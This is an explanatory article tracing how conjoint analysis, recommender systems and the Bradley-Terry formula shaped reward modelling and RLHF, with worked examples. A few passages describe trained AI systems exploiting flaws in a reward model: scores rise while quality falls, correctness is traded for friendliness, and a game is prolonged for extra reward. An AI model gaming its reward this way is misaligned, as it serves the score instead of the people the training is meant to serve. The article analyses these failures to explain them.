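# How conjoint analysis and recommender systems shaped preference learning for AI alignment

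## What are conjoint analysis, recommender systems and preference learning?

Preference learning means inferring what people value from their choices, rankings, ratings or behaviour. Market researchers have done it since the early 1970s with conjoint analysis, a survey method that estimates how much people value each feature of a product from their reactions to whole products. Online shops and media services do it with recommender systems, which predict what a customer will like from what that customer and others have bought, watched or rated. AI developers do it to train chatbots and robots. They ask people to compare two pieces of a system's behaviour, fit a model that predicts the answers, and train the system to do what the model predicts people will prefer.

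The most recent use is in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people actually want. Preference learning is appealing there partly because nobody has to write down the goal in advance. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford textbook (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025), credits economics, psychology and human-computer interaction research with many of the insights behind preference learning. That general credit leaves open which ideas moved between the fields, how they moved, and whether the precautions that went with them moved too.

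### A survey about laptops

Suppose a manufacturer wants to know which laptop to build. *Managerial Overview of Conjoint Analysis* (Orme, 2019) describes laptops by five features: brand, hard drive, battery life, screen size and price. There are four brands and three possible values, or levels, for each of the other features, which makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 different laptops, too many for any respondent to judge. But if the value of a laptop is the sum of the values of its feature levels, the researcher can calculate the value of each level, called its part-worth, from a respondent's ratings of only eighteen to twenty-four carefully chosen laptops.

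Orme's imaginary buyer gives a Dell laptop 20 points for the brand, 50 for a 750 GB drive, 5 for a seven-hour battery, 15 for an 11-inch screen and 30 for a price of $899. The total of 120 is meaningful only in comparison with another laptop's total. By comparing the two, the researcher can predict which laptop this buyer would choose.

Since the 1990s, researchers have increasingly asked people for choices instead of ratings. A typical question offers a well-equipped Dell at $1,199, a middling Acer at $899, a basic HP at $599, or the option of buying none, and each respondent answers perhaps eight to fifteen such questions. People rating features often call all of them important, but choosing forces them to give something up. *Note on Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser, 2015) shows how much a single choice can reveal. If two phones differ only in that one has a camera and costs $20 more, a person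 who chooses the cheaper phone values the camera at less than $20.

Managers can use answers from a few hundred respondents to simulate a market. For example, they can lower the price of their own laptop in the simulation and estimate how many buyers would switch from a competitor. Conjoint analysis is also widely used outside marketing. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) lists studies of attitudes to immigration, patients' preferences between treatments, and what older adults want from a care robot.

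### A film service that learns from its viewers

Recommender systems rarely use questionnaires. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) already counted Amazon and Netflix among the companies that had made recommendations a prominent part of their websites. New Netflix members may pick a few favourite titles, but their later activity soon overrides these choices. Netflix says it considers what members watch, how long they watch, whether they finish, how they rate titles, and what members with similar tastes enjoy. It combines these signals with information about the films, such as genre and cast, and puts the most strongly recommended titles at the top of the page and the start of each row.

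Netflix members used to rate films with stars. *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, a notice to members, announced a switch to thumbs up and thumbs down. The stars beside each title were replaced by a percentage match, which Netflix predicts from the member's viewing habits. Members still rate titles occasionally, but most of the evidence about their preferences comes from their viewing.

### An annotator and two chatbot answers

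Chatbot training uses people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements on chatbot answers. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One chatbot answers only "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and advises the user to check a recent source. The person then marks the better answer.

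The two answers differ in accuracy, length and caution, so one mark isn't enough to tell which difference mattered. In the laptop survey, the researcher would have varied the laptops' features separately, but the developer relies on a very large number of comparisons and a flexible model to separate the effects of these differences.

Developers want such comparisons because they train their systems with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A system acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. After many trials it settles on a sensible rule, such as turning the heater on whenever the room is below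 70°F. Researchers call such a rule, which links each situation to an action, a policy. In a chatbot, the language model is the policy, the user's message is the situation, and the whole answer is the action.

A designer can write the thermostat's reward in one line, but nobody can do that for a helpful answer or a good backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. The contractors picked the better clip, usually within three to five seconds, and a neural network learned to score behaviour to match their choices. Such a network is called a reward model. It is trained on human judgements to give a behaviour or a text a single score for an AI system to maximise. About an hour of human judgement was enough to teach a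 simulated robot to do a backflip.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure of fitting a reward model and then training a system to score well on it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the system to imitate and then ranked the system's own answers. The researchers trained the reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to raise the system's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that developers call post-training. Lambert describes it alongside newer methods that reward a system for answers a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

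### What the practices share and where they part

A part-worth, a predicted liking for a film and a reward score are all estimates of a hidden value, inferred from what people did. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes the common pattern, from recommender systems to robotics and language, as asking people to choose between two options and inferring their underlying utility from the choice. In practice, the methods differ more than this shared idea suggests. The description fits the annotator better than the film viewer, who sees a whole page of titles and may choose none of them.

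| | Laptop survey | Film service | Chatbot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A few hundred respondents | Every user, in the course of watching | Hired annotators, 40 of them for InstructGPT |
| What they see | Products that a researcher designed | Titles that the system ranked for them | Answers that AI systems wrote |
| What they give | Ratings or choices | Thumbs, starts, finishes, viewing time | A choice or ranking of answers |
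| Who or what uses the result | A manager, who reads it | A program that ranks the next page | A training program that maximises it |

The last row matters most for alignment. A manager who reads that buyers would pay an implausibly high price for a purple keyboard can check the data and ask an engineer. A training program doesn't make these checks. It searches for whatever scores highest, so if the reward model overrates some odd kind of answer, the search tends to find it. The score then keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call reward overoptimisation. Developers usually limit it with a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

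Researchers using conjoint analysis can maximise the learned scores as well as read them. Orme notes that computer search can find the laptop with the highest predicted share or profit. But the search runs over a list of laptops that the researcher drew up, and a person looks at the winner before a factory builds it. A chatbot's possible answers aren't limited to such a list. Recommender systems fall somewhere in between, because the catalogue is finite but the program acts on its estimates millions of times without anyone checking.

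### Stated and revealed, explicit and implicit

Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they would choose, from revealed preferences, which show in their actual behaviour. Sales figures record revealed preferences. The laptop survey collects stated preferences, because a respondent who picks the Dell spends no money and takes nothing home. The advantage of a survey is that the researcher controls which options people see. If every laptop on sale with a large drive is also expensive, researchers can't use sales figures to separate the appeal of the drive from the deterrent of the price, but they can include a cheap laptop with a large drive in a survey.

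Builders of recommender systems instead distinguish explicit feedback, a deliberate judgement such as a star rating, from implicit feedback, a by-product of use such as a click or an hour of viewing. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky describe a television recommender they built without ratings and list problems with implicit feedback. A television may be on while the viewer is asleep, and a purchase may be a gift. Someone who never watched a programme may dislike it or may never have heard of it. The amount of use can also mislead, since people may watch their favourite film only once but watch a series they merely like every week.

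Netflix's description of its own system shows how easily what a recommender system predicts can shift from enjoyment to viewing. Netflix writes in one place that it estimates the chance that a member will enjoy a title, and in another that its algorithms predict what the member is most likely to watch. People often enjoy what they watch, but they may also finish a bad series out of habit.

The annotator's choice is explicit feedback, and it is closer to stated than to revealed preference because annotators judge answers to other people's questions and do not have to act on the advice. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the system to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. When a company trains on the reactions of ordinary chatbot users instead, its evidence is more like the film service's and has many of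 the same problems.

### How a method gets from one field to another

Two fields can come to use the same method in three ways. The easiest to establish is documented borrowing, in which a paper cites an earlier method and uses it. For example, Christiano and colleagues write that their way of fitting rewards "follows the Bradley-Terry model", and they cite the statisticians who published it in 1952. The model turns the difference between two options' scores into the chance of choosing one over the other.

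Common ancestry means that both fields took the method from the same older source, not from each other. Hauser's account of choice-based conjoint analysis uses a logit model, a standard tool in economics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula behind RLHF as a binary logit model, the version for two options. A marketer and an AI developer may therefore fit the same kind of equation even if the developer has never read any marketing research.

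Independent reinvention means arriving at a method that others already had, without having learned it from them. The pairwise formula was itself reinvented this way after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1929 as a method for rating chess players.

A citation can show that a researcher borrowed an idea, but a missing citation doesn't prove that they reinvented it, because they may have learned it from a lecture or textbook without citing anyone. Research on similar subjects can also develop with little contact. For example, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from someone's behaviour, is closely related to reward modelling, but Lambert finds little mention of it in the literature on RLHF and attributes this to the engineering path that developers happened to follow.

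### What becomes of a known failure

Each of these methods rests on assumptions about people that are sometimes false, and researchers have added safeguards for the problems they noticed. For example, the simplest version of the pairwise formula implies that people almost never make mistakes when one option is much better. People do make such mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that an annotator answers at random.

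When a method moves to a new field, three verdicts are possible on any failure that the older field already knew:

- Carried over with its safeguard: the new field took the assumption and the protection together.
- Forgotten: the new field took the assumption and left the safeguard behind.
- Found again: the new field ran into the failure in its own work and devised a protection that the older field already had.

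"Forgotten" describes the practice of a field, and individual researchers in it may well have known better. The charge also requires evidence that the safeguard existed when the method moved to its new use, and that the new use depends on the assumption. A good test is heterogeneity, the statistical term for real differences in what people value. By 1995 conjoint researchers had a statistical method to estimate separate part-worths for each respondent, so the dates fit the charge. A standard reward model gives one score for everybody, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference. Whether a single score does serious harm depends on how much annotators and users disagree, and about what.

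### A short timeline

- 1927: The psychologist Louis Thurstone publishes a model of how people compare two things.
- 1952: Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry publish the pairwise formula that reward models later adopt.
- 1964: Duncan Luce and John Tukey propose conjoint measurement, a theory in mathematical psychology.
- 1971: Paul Green and Vithala Rao apply conjoint measurement to marketing.
- 1990s: Choice questions become popular in conjoint surveys, which had relied on ratings and rankings.
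- 2008: Hu and colleagues publish their method for learning from television viewing alone.
- 2009: Koren and colleagues report the lessons of the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings.
- 2017: Christiano and colleagues train simulated robots and game-playing systems on human comparisons.
- 2019: Researchers at OpenAI apply the same approach to language models.
- 2022: Ouyang and colleagues present InstructGPT, and OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November.
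- 2023: Direct preference optimisation lets developers train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

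## Where does the formula that turns comparisons into scores come from?

Between 1927 and 1974, two psychologists, a mathematician, a pair of statisticians and an economist arrived at the Bradley-Terry formula or something very close to it. They were working on different problems, and knowing what each was trying to measure makes the formula's assumptions easier to understand.

### Handwriting, chess and roast pork

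Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure things that no physical instrument could, such as the excellence of a child's handwriting or people's opinions on a public dispute. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he began with the fact that people are inconsistent. An observer who compares the same two specimens, A and B, several times may prefer A on some occasions and B on others. Thurstone used this inconsistency as the unit of measurement. If the observer prefers A 95 per cent of the time, A and B must be far apart relative to how much the apparent quality of each fluctuates, and if the figure is 55 per cent, they must be close together.

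Thurstone's full law allows some specimens to fluctuate more than others, but fitting it takes a lot of data. Thurstone calculated that it can't be solved with fewer than five specimens, each compared with all the others. The simplest version, Case V, assumes that every specimen fluctuates equally. Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a less drastic simplification to be more useful. Thurstone also thought it safe to pool a group's judgements only if the group was "not split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". The standard reward model assumes both equal noise and a group without such splits.

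Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, wanted a fair way to rank chess players. *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, the 2001 English translation of his paper, explains that tournaments usually had every player meet every other the same number of times. Organisers could then rank players by games won, but this is unfair if some players have had more games or stronger opponents. Zermelo gave each player a positive number for strength and set the chance of winning equal to the player's own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. The best estimates are the strengths that make the actual results most probable. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, observes that Zermelo asserted this formula without deriving it from a theory of how people play.

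Hardly anyone noticed Zermelo's paper. David and Edwards (2001) write in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* that two mathematicians brought it to statisticians' attention only in the mid-1960s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had already published the same formula in 1952, with nearly the same method of calculation. They did not cite Zermelo, and Glickman thinks they may not have known of his paper.

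Bradley and Terry were working on taste tests. Some accounts, including the Stanford textbook on preference learning, say they were ranking chess players, but it was Zermelo who did that. Bradley (1953) presented their method to food researchers in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, in work done under a contract with the US Bureau of Agricultural Economics. Tasters tire quickly and use rating scales in different ways, so it helps to give them two samples at a time and ask only which is better.

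Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalls the example from the 1952 paper. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three different diets, tasting each pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the pork from diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. With both judges' choices pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, which is no clear difference. Bradley uses the example to illustrate a statistical test for whether groups of judges disagree, and here the disagreement accounts for most of the effect. So the taste-testing literature had a way to check whether one set of scores can represent several people long before anyone trained a reward model.

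### From pairs to menus, and from menus to trains

The psychologist Duncan Luce wanted a rule for choices from a menu of any size. Luce's choice axiom (1959) requires that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that each option must then have a positive number attached to it, and that the chance of choosing an option is its number divided by the total for the menu. For a menu of two, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Luce reached it without assuming anything about noise, but the axiom is itself a strong assumption, and people often violate it when two options are near copies of each other.

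The economist Daniel McFadden needed to forecast travel. Planners in 1970 used "gravity models", which predicted the traffic between two zones from their size and the travel time between them. These models were of little use for predicting what would happen if a city built a new railway. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine in 2002 that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak, so in this case the borrowing is documented. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* presented the method, first as a working paper (McFadden, 1972) and then in print in 1974.

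McFadden's important step was to calculate an option's value from its measured features, such as cost and waiting time, each with its own weight. A researcher who knows how much commuters dislike waiting can then predict how many will take a train that doesn't exist yet, whereas one chess player's strength can't be used to predict the results of another who has never competed. Statisticians also extended the Bradley-Terry model to use features. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* credits A. Springall with a version in which the logarithm of an option's rating is a weighted sum of its features.

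McFadden tested the method on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), then under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of trips to work. McFadden's team predicted 6.3 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. But McFadden admits that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using the bus. A model can predict a total accurately even when its weights are wrong, and those errors may matter when somebody uses the weights to design something new.

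### Deriving the formula

Let option A have the value uA and option B the value uB. Each time a person looks at them, some random noise is added to both values, eA to the first and eB to the second. It might come from mood, lapses of attention or a detail that happens to catch the eye. The person picks A if

uA + eA > uB + eB, or equivalently if eB − eA < uA − uB.

The chance of choosing A is therefore the chance that the difference in noise is smaller than the difference in value. This is the random utility model for two options, and the only remaining choice is what kind of noise to assume.

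If the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, their difference is also normal, with standard deviation √2 × s. In this model, known as Thurstone's Case V, the chance of choosing A is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below (uA − uB)/(√2 × s).

Now suppose instead that each noise term follows the extreme-value or Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. The chance that such a term falls below a number z is exp(−exp(−z)). Write d for uA − uB. For a given eA, option A wins if eB is below d + eA, which has the chance exp(−exp(−(d + eA))). To get the overall chance, average this over all values of eA. With the substitution t = exp(−eA), the average becomes the integral of exp(−t × (1 + exp(−d))) from zero to infinity, and that equals 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Hence

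P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB))).

Zermelo's strengths are the exponentials of these values. If A's strength is exp(uA) and B's is exp(uB), then A's share of the total is the same fraction. Bradley and Terry already recommended working with the logarithms of the strengths in their 1952 paper, because differences between options are then distances on a linear scale. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000) quotes the passage.

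The formula came before its explanation in terms of noise in people's judgments. Bradley describes the 1952 model as a heuristic extension of the statistics of coin tossing. A year later, following a suggestion from the statistician R. A. Fisher, Bradley showed that replacing Thurstone's normal curve with the very similar logistic curve produces the formula exactly. The derivation from extreme-value noise dates from the 1960s. Researchers adopted the logistic curve because it was easier to calculate with and extend, not because they had measured people's errors and found that shape. In practice the two curves give very similar results, as in the comparisons Bradley cites.

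### A prediction that a survey can refute

Suppose people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time. The formula then puts the scores of A and B 1 apart, since 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is 0.731. If people also choose B over C 73 per cent of the time, B and C are 1 apart too. A and C are therefore 2 apart, and the formula predicts that people will choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer, because 73 per cent means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and 2.7 × 2.7 is about 7.3 to 1, or 88 per cent. Thurstone's normal curve predicts 89 per cent, and it would take thousands of answers to tell the two predictions apart.

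A survey can test this by asking people to compare A and C directly. With 400 answers for each pair, chance could easily explain a result of 86 per cent, but not one of 75 per cent. If the result were 75 per cent, no set of three scores could reproduce all three percentages.

Bradley demonstrates the general test on 372 comparisons of four versions of a food product. The fitted model predicts, for example, that version 2 would win about 44 of its 63 comparisons with version 3, and version 2 won 46. If the model were correct, chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one found across all the pairs more than a third of the time. Nobody had compared versions 3 and 4, but their scores imply that version 3 would win about 62 per cent of the time. Bradley reports that the model usually fits data from food and consumer tests well. When it fails, the reason is often that one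 product has a characteristic that the others lack.

The test needs loops of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. If people compare only A with B, some gap between the two scores will fit any percentage, so no result could disprove the model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that a single score can reproduce people's choices only if the log odds around every loop add up to zero. In the example they do, since 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

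If the condition fails, developers can still fit the model, but the result may be badly misleading. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that the fit can reverse the order of two items even if the majority is right about every pair. For example, suppose people choose A over B and A over C 51 per cent of the time, and B over C 99 per cent of the time. The majority prefers A to both B and C. But Zermelo proved that when every pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank options by total wins. In 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 148 times and A only 102, so B gets the higher score.

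This is harder to notice in chatbot training than in a taste test. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the items in RLHF are typically unique pairs of a question and an answer, so there may be few repeated comparisons from which to calculate a percentage, let alone complete a loop. Checking how often a reward model predicts choices held out of its training is useful, but it doesn't test whether a single score is the right way to describe preferences.

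### What choices cannot reveal

The formula uses only the difference uA − uB. If every score rises by 100, the predicted choices stay the same, so the data can't show whether the options are all excellent or all terrible. Zermelo dealt with this by fixing the sum of the strengths, and Thurstone by setting one specimen at zero. These conventions make the numbers unique without adding any information about quality.

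Comparisons tell us even less about reward model scores, because annotators usually compare two answers to the same question. A developer could add 5 to the score of every answer to one question and subtract 3 from every answer to another without changing the model's predictions for these comparisons. An answer that scores 4 on a medical question is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on a request for a poem. Zermelo found the same problem in tournaments where players split into groups that never played each other. *ResponseRank* concludes that scores are comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons.

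The size of the gaps is also uncertain, because doubling all the values and the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged. Bradley-Terry reward models avoid this problem by setting the scale of the noise to 1, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes explicit. A gap of 2 is then twice as large as a gap of 1, assuming the noise is the same for both. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) shows how this assumption can fail. In its example, people prefer B to A 71 per cent of the time and C to B just as often. The second gap is one and a half times as large as the first, but the noise is larger by the same proportion.

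When half the annotators choose A and half choose B, the pooled percentages also don't show whether everyone is indifferent or two camps hold strong, opposite views. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone can't identify the distribution of preferences among differing annotators, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

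### Adding scores up and maximising them

Suppose Anna chooses A over B 88 per cent of the time and Ben chooses B over A 73 per cent of the time. Fitting their choices separately gives a score gap of 2 in favour of A for Anna and 1 in favour of B for Ben, so A wins when the gaps are added. But Anna's gap may be larger only because she answered more carefully, not because she cares more, in which case the sum gives her extra influence for being careful. Koyejo therefore tells students in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, to normalise the scale before comparing results across datasets. Normalising puts the numbers in a common unit, but it can't show that one unit means the same to Anna as to Ben.

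A program that only has to pick the highest-scoring answer to one question can ignore the constant and the scale, since neither affects which answer comes first. But RLHF usually maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as Liu, Shi and Sun set out. The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(score/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

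Suppose that two answers start out equally likely and that τ is 0.5. If careful annotators prefer the better answer 73 per cent of the time, the gap between the two scores is 1 and the ideal trained system gives that answer 88 per cent of the time. If hurried annotators with the same values prefer it only 62 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.5 and the system gives it 73 per cent of the time, so their carelessness weakens the training.

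Developers can correct for this by lowering τ, but only if the noise is the same for every quality. Annotators can see at a glance that an answer is friendly, but they may miss an error in a calculation. Friendliness then produces a large gap in scores and correctness a small one, even if the annotators care far more about correctness. A system that maximises the total score will therefore sacrifice some correctness for friendliness. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* makes the related point that the comparisons that matter most for alignment are often not the easiest ones.

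Even adding a constant to the scores can affect behaviour when a system receives a score at every step. Adding 1 to each step's score doesn't change a comparison between two video clips of equal length, but a system that can end a game early now gets a higher total score by keeping it going.

One remedy is to collect another kind of judgement alongside comparisons. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a model with normal noise whose size can vary from answer to answer. It proves that comparisons alone cannot determine the level or scale of the scores, but that adding judgements of single answers against two fixed thresholds is enough to determine both. In 1953 Bradley quoted a similar warning from two food researchers, who said that a numerical rating scale often turns out to be a "rubber yardstick" unless tasters also get more than one fixed standard to judge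 against.

### The same equation in a survey and in a reward model

A choice between two laptops and a choice between two chatbot answers lead to the same calculation.

| | Choice-based conjoint analysis | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Two laptops, A and B | Two answers to one question, A and B |
| How the score u is computed | Add the part-worths of the laptop's features | Run the question and the answer through a neural network |
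| Chance of choosing A | 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB))) | 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB))) |
| What the fitting minimises | The average of −log(predicted chance of the actual choice) | The average of −log(predicted chance of the actual choice) |

Machine-learning researchers call the last row the loss, and statisticians call minimising it maximum likelihood. If A scores 1 more than B and the person chooses A, the loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is −log(0.27), or about 1.31, and the fitting procedure adjusts the part-worths or the network to narrow the gap between the two scores. Conjoint surveys often show more than two products. The chance of choosing A then takes Luce's form, exp(uA) divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the products on the menu. With two products, this reduces to the formula in the table.

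The scores are also more alike than they appear in the table. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a reward model in which a language model converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. If the lists are held fixed, fitting the weights is logistic regression on the differences between two lists, just as fitting a basic conjoint model is logistic regression on the differences between two laptops' features.

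The laptop survey from the previous section needs eleven independent part-worths, three for the four brands and two for each of the other four features. A reward model built on LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, has 4,096 numbers in its list, and training usually changes both their weights and how the network computes them. The survey researcher chose the features and knows what each part-worth means, but the 4,096 numbers have no labels, so a developer has to run a separate test to find out how much the score depends on an answer's length.

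## How does conjoint analysis work out what people value?

Conjoint analysis takes its name from conjoint measurement, a mathematical theory of when a person's rankings justify putting numbers on what they value. The theory included conditions that researchers could check, but the marketers who built a survey method on it mostly assumed that the conditions held. Over the following decades, they developed other ways to find out when their model was wrong.

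### From a theory of measurement to a deck of cards

In 1940 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science concluded that psychological attributes could not be measured scientifically. Length can be measured by laying rods end to end, but preferences can't be combined this way. The economist Gérard Debreu found a way around this problem, as did Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey, working independently of him. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) used a geometrical result about three families of parallel lines. Luce and Tukey published a more general, algebraic version in 1964. They showed that if a person's ranking of combinations of features meets certain conditions, each level of each feature can be given a number so that adding the numbers for each combination reproduces the ranking.

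The most informative condition is double cancellation. Suppose a person ranks nine laptops that combine three battery lives with three screen sizes, and that the value of each laptop is the sum of a part-worth for its battery life and one for its screen size. The person prefers 12 hours with a 13-inch screen to 9 hours with a 15-inch screen, so going from 9 to 12 hours is worth more than going from 13 to 15 inches. The person also prefers 9 hours with an 11-inch screen to 6 hours with a 13-inch screen, so going from 6 to 9 hours is worth more than going from 11 to 13 inches. Together, these preferences imply that going from 6 to 12 hours is worth more than going from 11 to 15 inches, so the person must prefer 12 hours with an 11-inch screen to 6 hours with a 15-inch screen. If the person ranks those two laptops the other way round, no set of part-worths can reproduce the ranking.

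Shortly before 1970, according to a history by the survey-software company Sawtooth Software, the marketing professor Paul Green saw that Luce and Tukey's article might help to explain how buyers make complex purchases. The abstract of Green and Vithala Rao's 1971 paper, which Green (1986) reprinted in *This Week's Citation Classic*, documents the borrowing by describing conjoint measurement as a recent technique "drawn from mathematical psychology". The two had been using statistical maps of how consumers perceive products, and they also wanted to measure trade-offs. Green recalls that the method matured with a review he wrote with V. Srinivasan in 1978, and that companies had by then applied it hundreds of times. In a typical early study, respondents sorted 16 to 32 cards, each describing a whole product, into ordered piles, then rated each card from 0 to 100 for how likely they were to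 buy.

The marketers kept the idea of adding up feature values but largely stopped testing it. Luce and Tukey had asked whether a ranking could come from a sum, whereas conjoint researchers assume that it does and estimate the feature values. Testing was hard in practice because the conditions apply to rankings without errors, and real respondents make mistakes. Testing double cancellation also takes at least three levels of each of two features and many combinations of them, while a respondent sees only a small selection of the possible products. But regression will produce part-worths from almost any set of ratings, even if the respondent doesn't judge products by adding up the values of their features.

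### Choices replace ratings

Louviere and Woodworth (1983) added the econometric half of the modern method by combining conjoint analysis with discrete choice theory, the branch of econometrics to which McFadden's travel forecasts belong. They used McFadden's model, the multinomial logit, to estimate the value of features from people's choices between products that the researcher had designed. In their abstract, they acknowledge "limited external validity evidence", meaning that they had little evidence that the results would hold in a real market. A similar paper, *Design and Analysis of Simulated Choice or Allocation Experiments in Travel Choice*, credits psychology, marketing and economics, and applies the method to how people travel and where they go.

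Choice-based conjoint analysis therefore has two documented origins. Haaijer and Wedel, in *Conjoint Choice Experiments*, describe the multinomial logit as the most frequently used model for its data, and Brauner calls the choice format the standard one today. Many economists and health researchers call it a discrete choice experiment. Some of them object to the name conjoint analysis, because the method's theory explains how people choose, not when rankings can be converted into numbers. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019) write that stated-preference methods remain controversial in economics, especially for valuing things that nobody sells, but that marketers and policy analysts widely accept choice-based conjoint analysis.

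### A small study, worked through

Suppose a manufacturer is considering three features of a laptop, each with two levels: a battery life of 14 or 8 hours, a screen of 13 or 15 inches, and a price of $900 or $1,100. That makes eight possible laptops. The researcher pairs each one with the laptop that differs from it in all three features, then asks 200 people which laptop they prefer in each of the four pairs.

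| With the 14-hour battery | With the 8-hour battery | Choose the 14-hour battery | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-inch, $900 | 15-inch, $1,100 | 88% | 2.0 |
| 15-inch, $1,100 | 13-inch, $900 | 50% | 0.0 |
| 15-inch, $900 | 13-inch, $1,100 | 77% | 1.2 |
| 13-inch, $1,100 | 15-inch, $900 | 69% | 0.8 |

The last column is the logarithm of the odds, which is the gap in scores that produces each percentage in the Bradley-Terry formula. To find the value of the longer battery, the researcher averages the four gaps: (2.0 + 0.0 + 1.2 + 0.8)/4 = 1.0. Averaging cancels out the effect of the screen, because the laptop with the longer battery has the smaller screen in two questions and the larger one in the other two. The effect of the price cancels out in the same way.

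To value the smaller screen, the researcher adds the gaps from the two questions in which the 14-hour laptop has a 13-inch screen, subtracts the other two gaps, and divides by four. This gives (2.0 + 0.8 − 0.0 − 1.2)/4 = 0.4 in favour of the smaller screen. The same calculation for price gives (2.0 + 1.2 − 0.0 − 0.8)/4 = 0.6 in favour of the cheaper laptop. A $200 saving is worth 0.6, so the smaller screen, at 0.4, is worth about $133 to these respondents. In a larger survey, no set of part-worths fits the answers exactly, so software finds the set that makes the actual choices most probable.

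The manufacturer can now predict the share of a new product. Suppose two laptops are already on sale. One has the 14-hour battery, a 15-inch screen and a price of $1,100, and scores 1.0. The other has the 8-hour battery, a 13-inch screen and a price of $900, and also scores 1.0, with 0.4 from the smaller screen and 0.6 from the lower price. The new laptop has the 14-hour battery, a 13-inch screen and a price of $1,100, so it scores 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4. Its predicted share is exp(1.4)/(exp(1.4) + exp(1.0) + exp(1.0)), or 43 per cent, although no respondent ever chose among these three laptops.

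### Why the features vary independently

Suppose the researcher had asked only the first and third questions, in which the laptop with the longer battery life is also the cheaper one. The gaps of 2.0 and 1.2 average 1.6, which is the combined value of the battery and the saving. The answers would fit perfectly whether the battery accounted for all of the 1.6 or the saving did, and asking 20,000 people instead of 200 wouldn't show which was true. Chatbot developers face the same problem if the more thorough of two answers is usually also the longer one.

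With more features and levels, a perfectly balanced survey is often too long. Brauner describes software that searches for the nearly balanced set of questions that leaves the least uncertainty about the part-worths. *Beyond Conjoint Analysis*, a review of the field by Netzer, Toubia and colleagues (2008), relays the advice to give every feature a similar number of levels, because that number can affect how important a feature appears. It also notes that a survey designed for precise part-worths isn't always the best one for the manager's decision, which may depend on a single quantity such as what buyers would pay for a better battery.

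Balance can't correct a model that is wrong about how values combine. Suppose the 200 respondents value the longer battery at only 0.6 and don't care about screen size by itself. But they want a laptop for travelling, so they add 0.8 for any laptop with both the longer battery and the smaller screen. The saving is worth 0.6, as before. These values produce the same four percentages, but the new laptop scores 1.4 against 0.6 for each competitor, and its predicted share is 53 per cent instead of 43.

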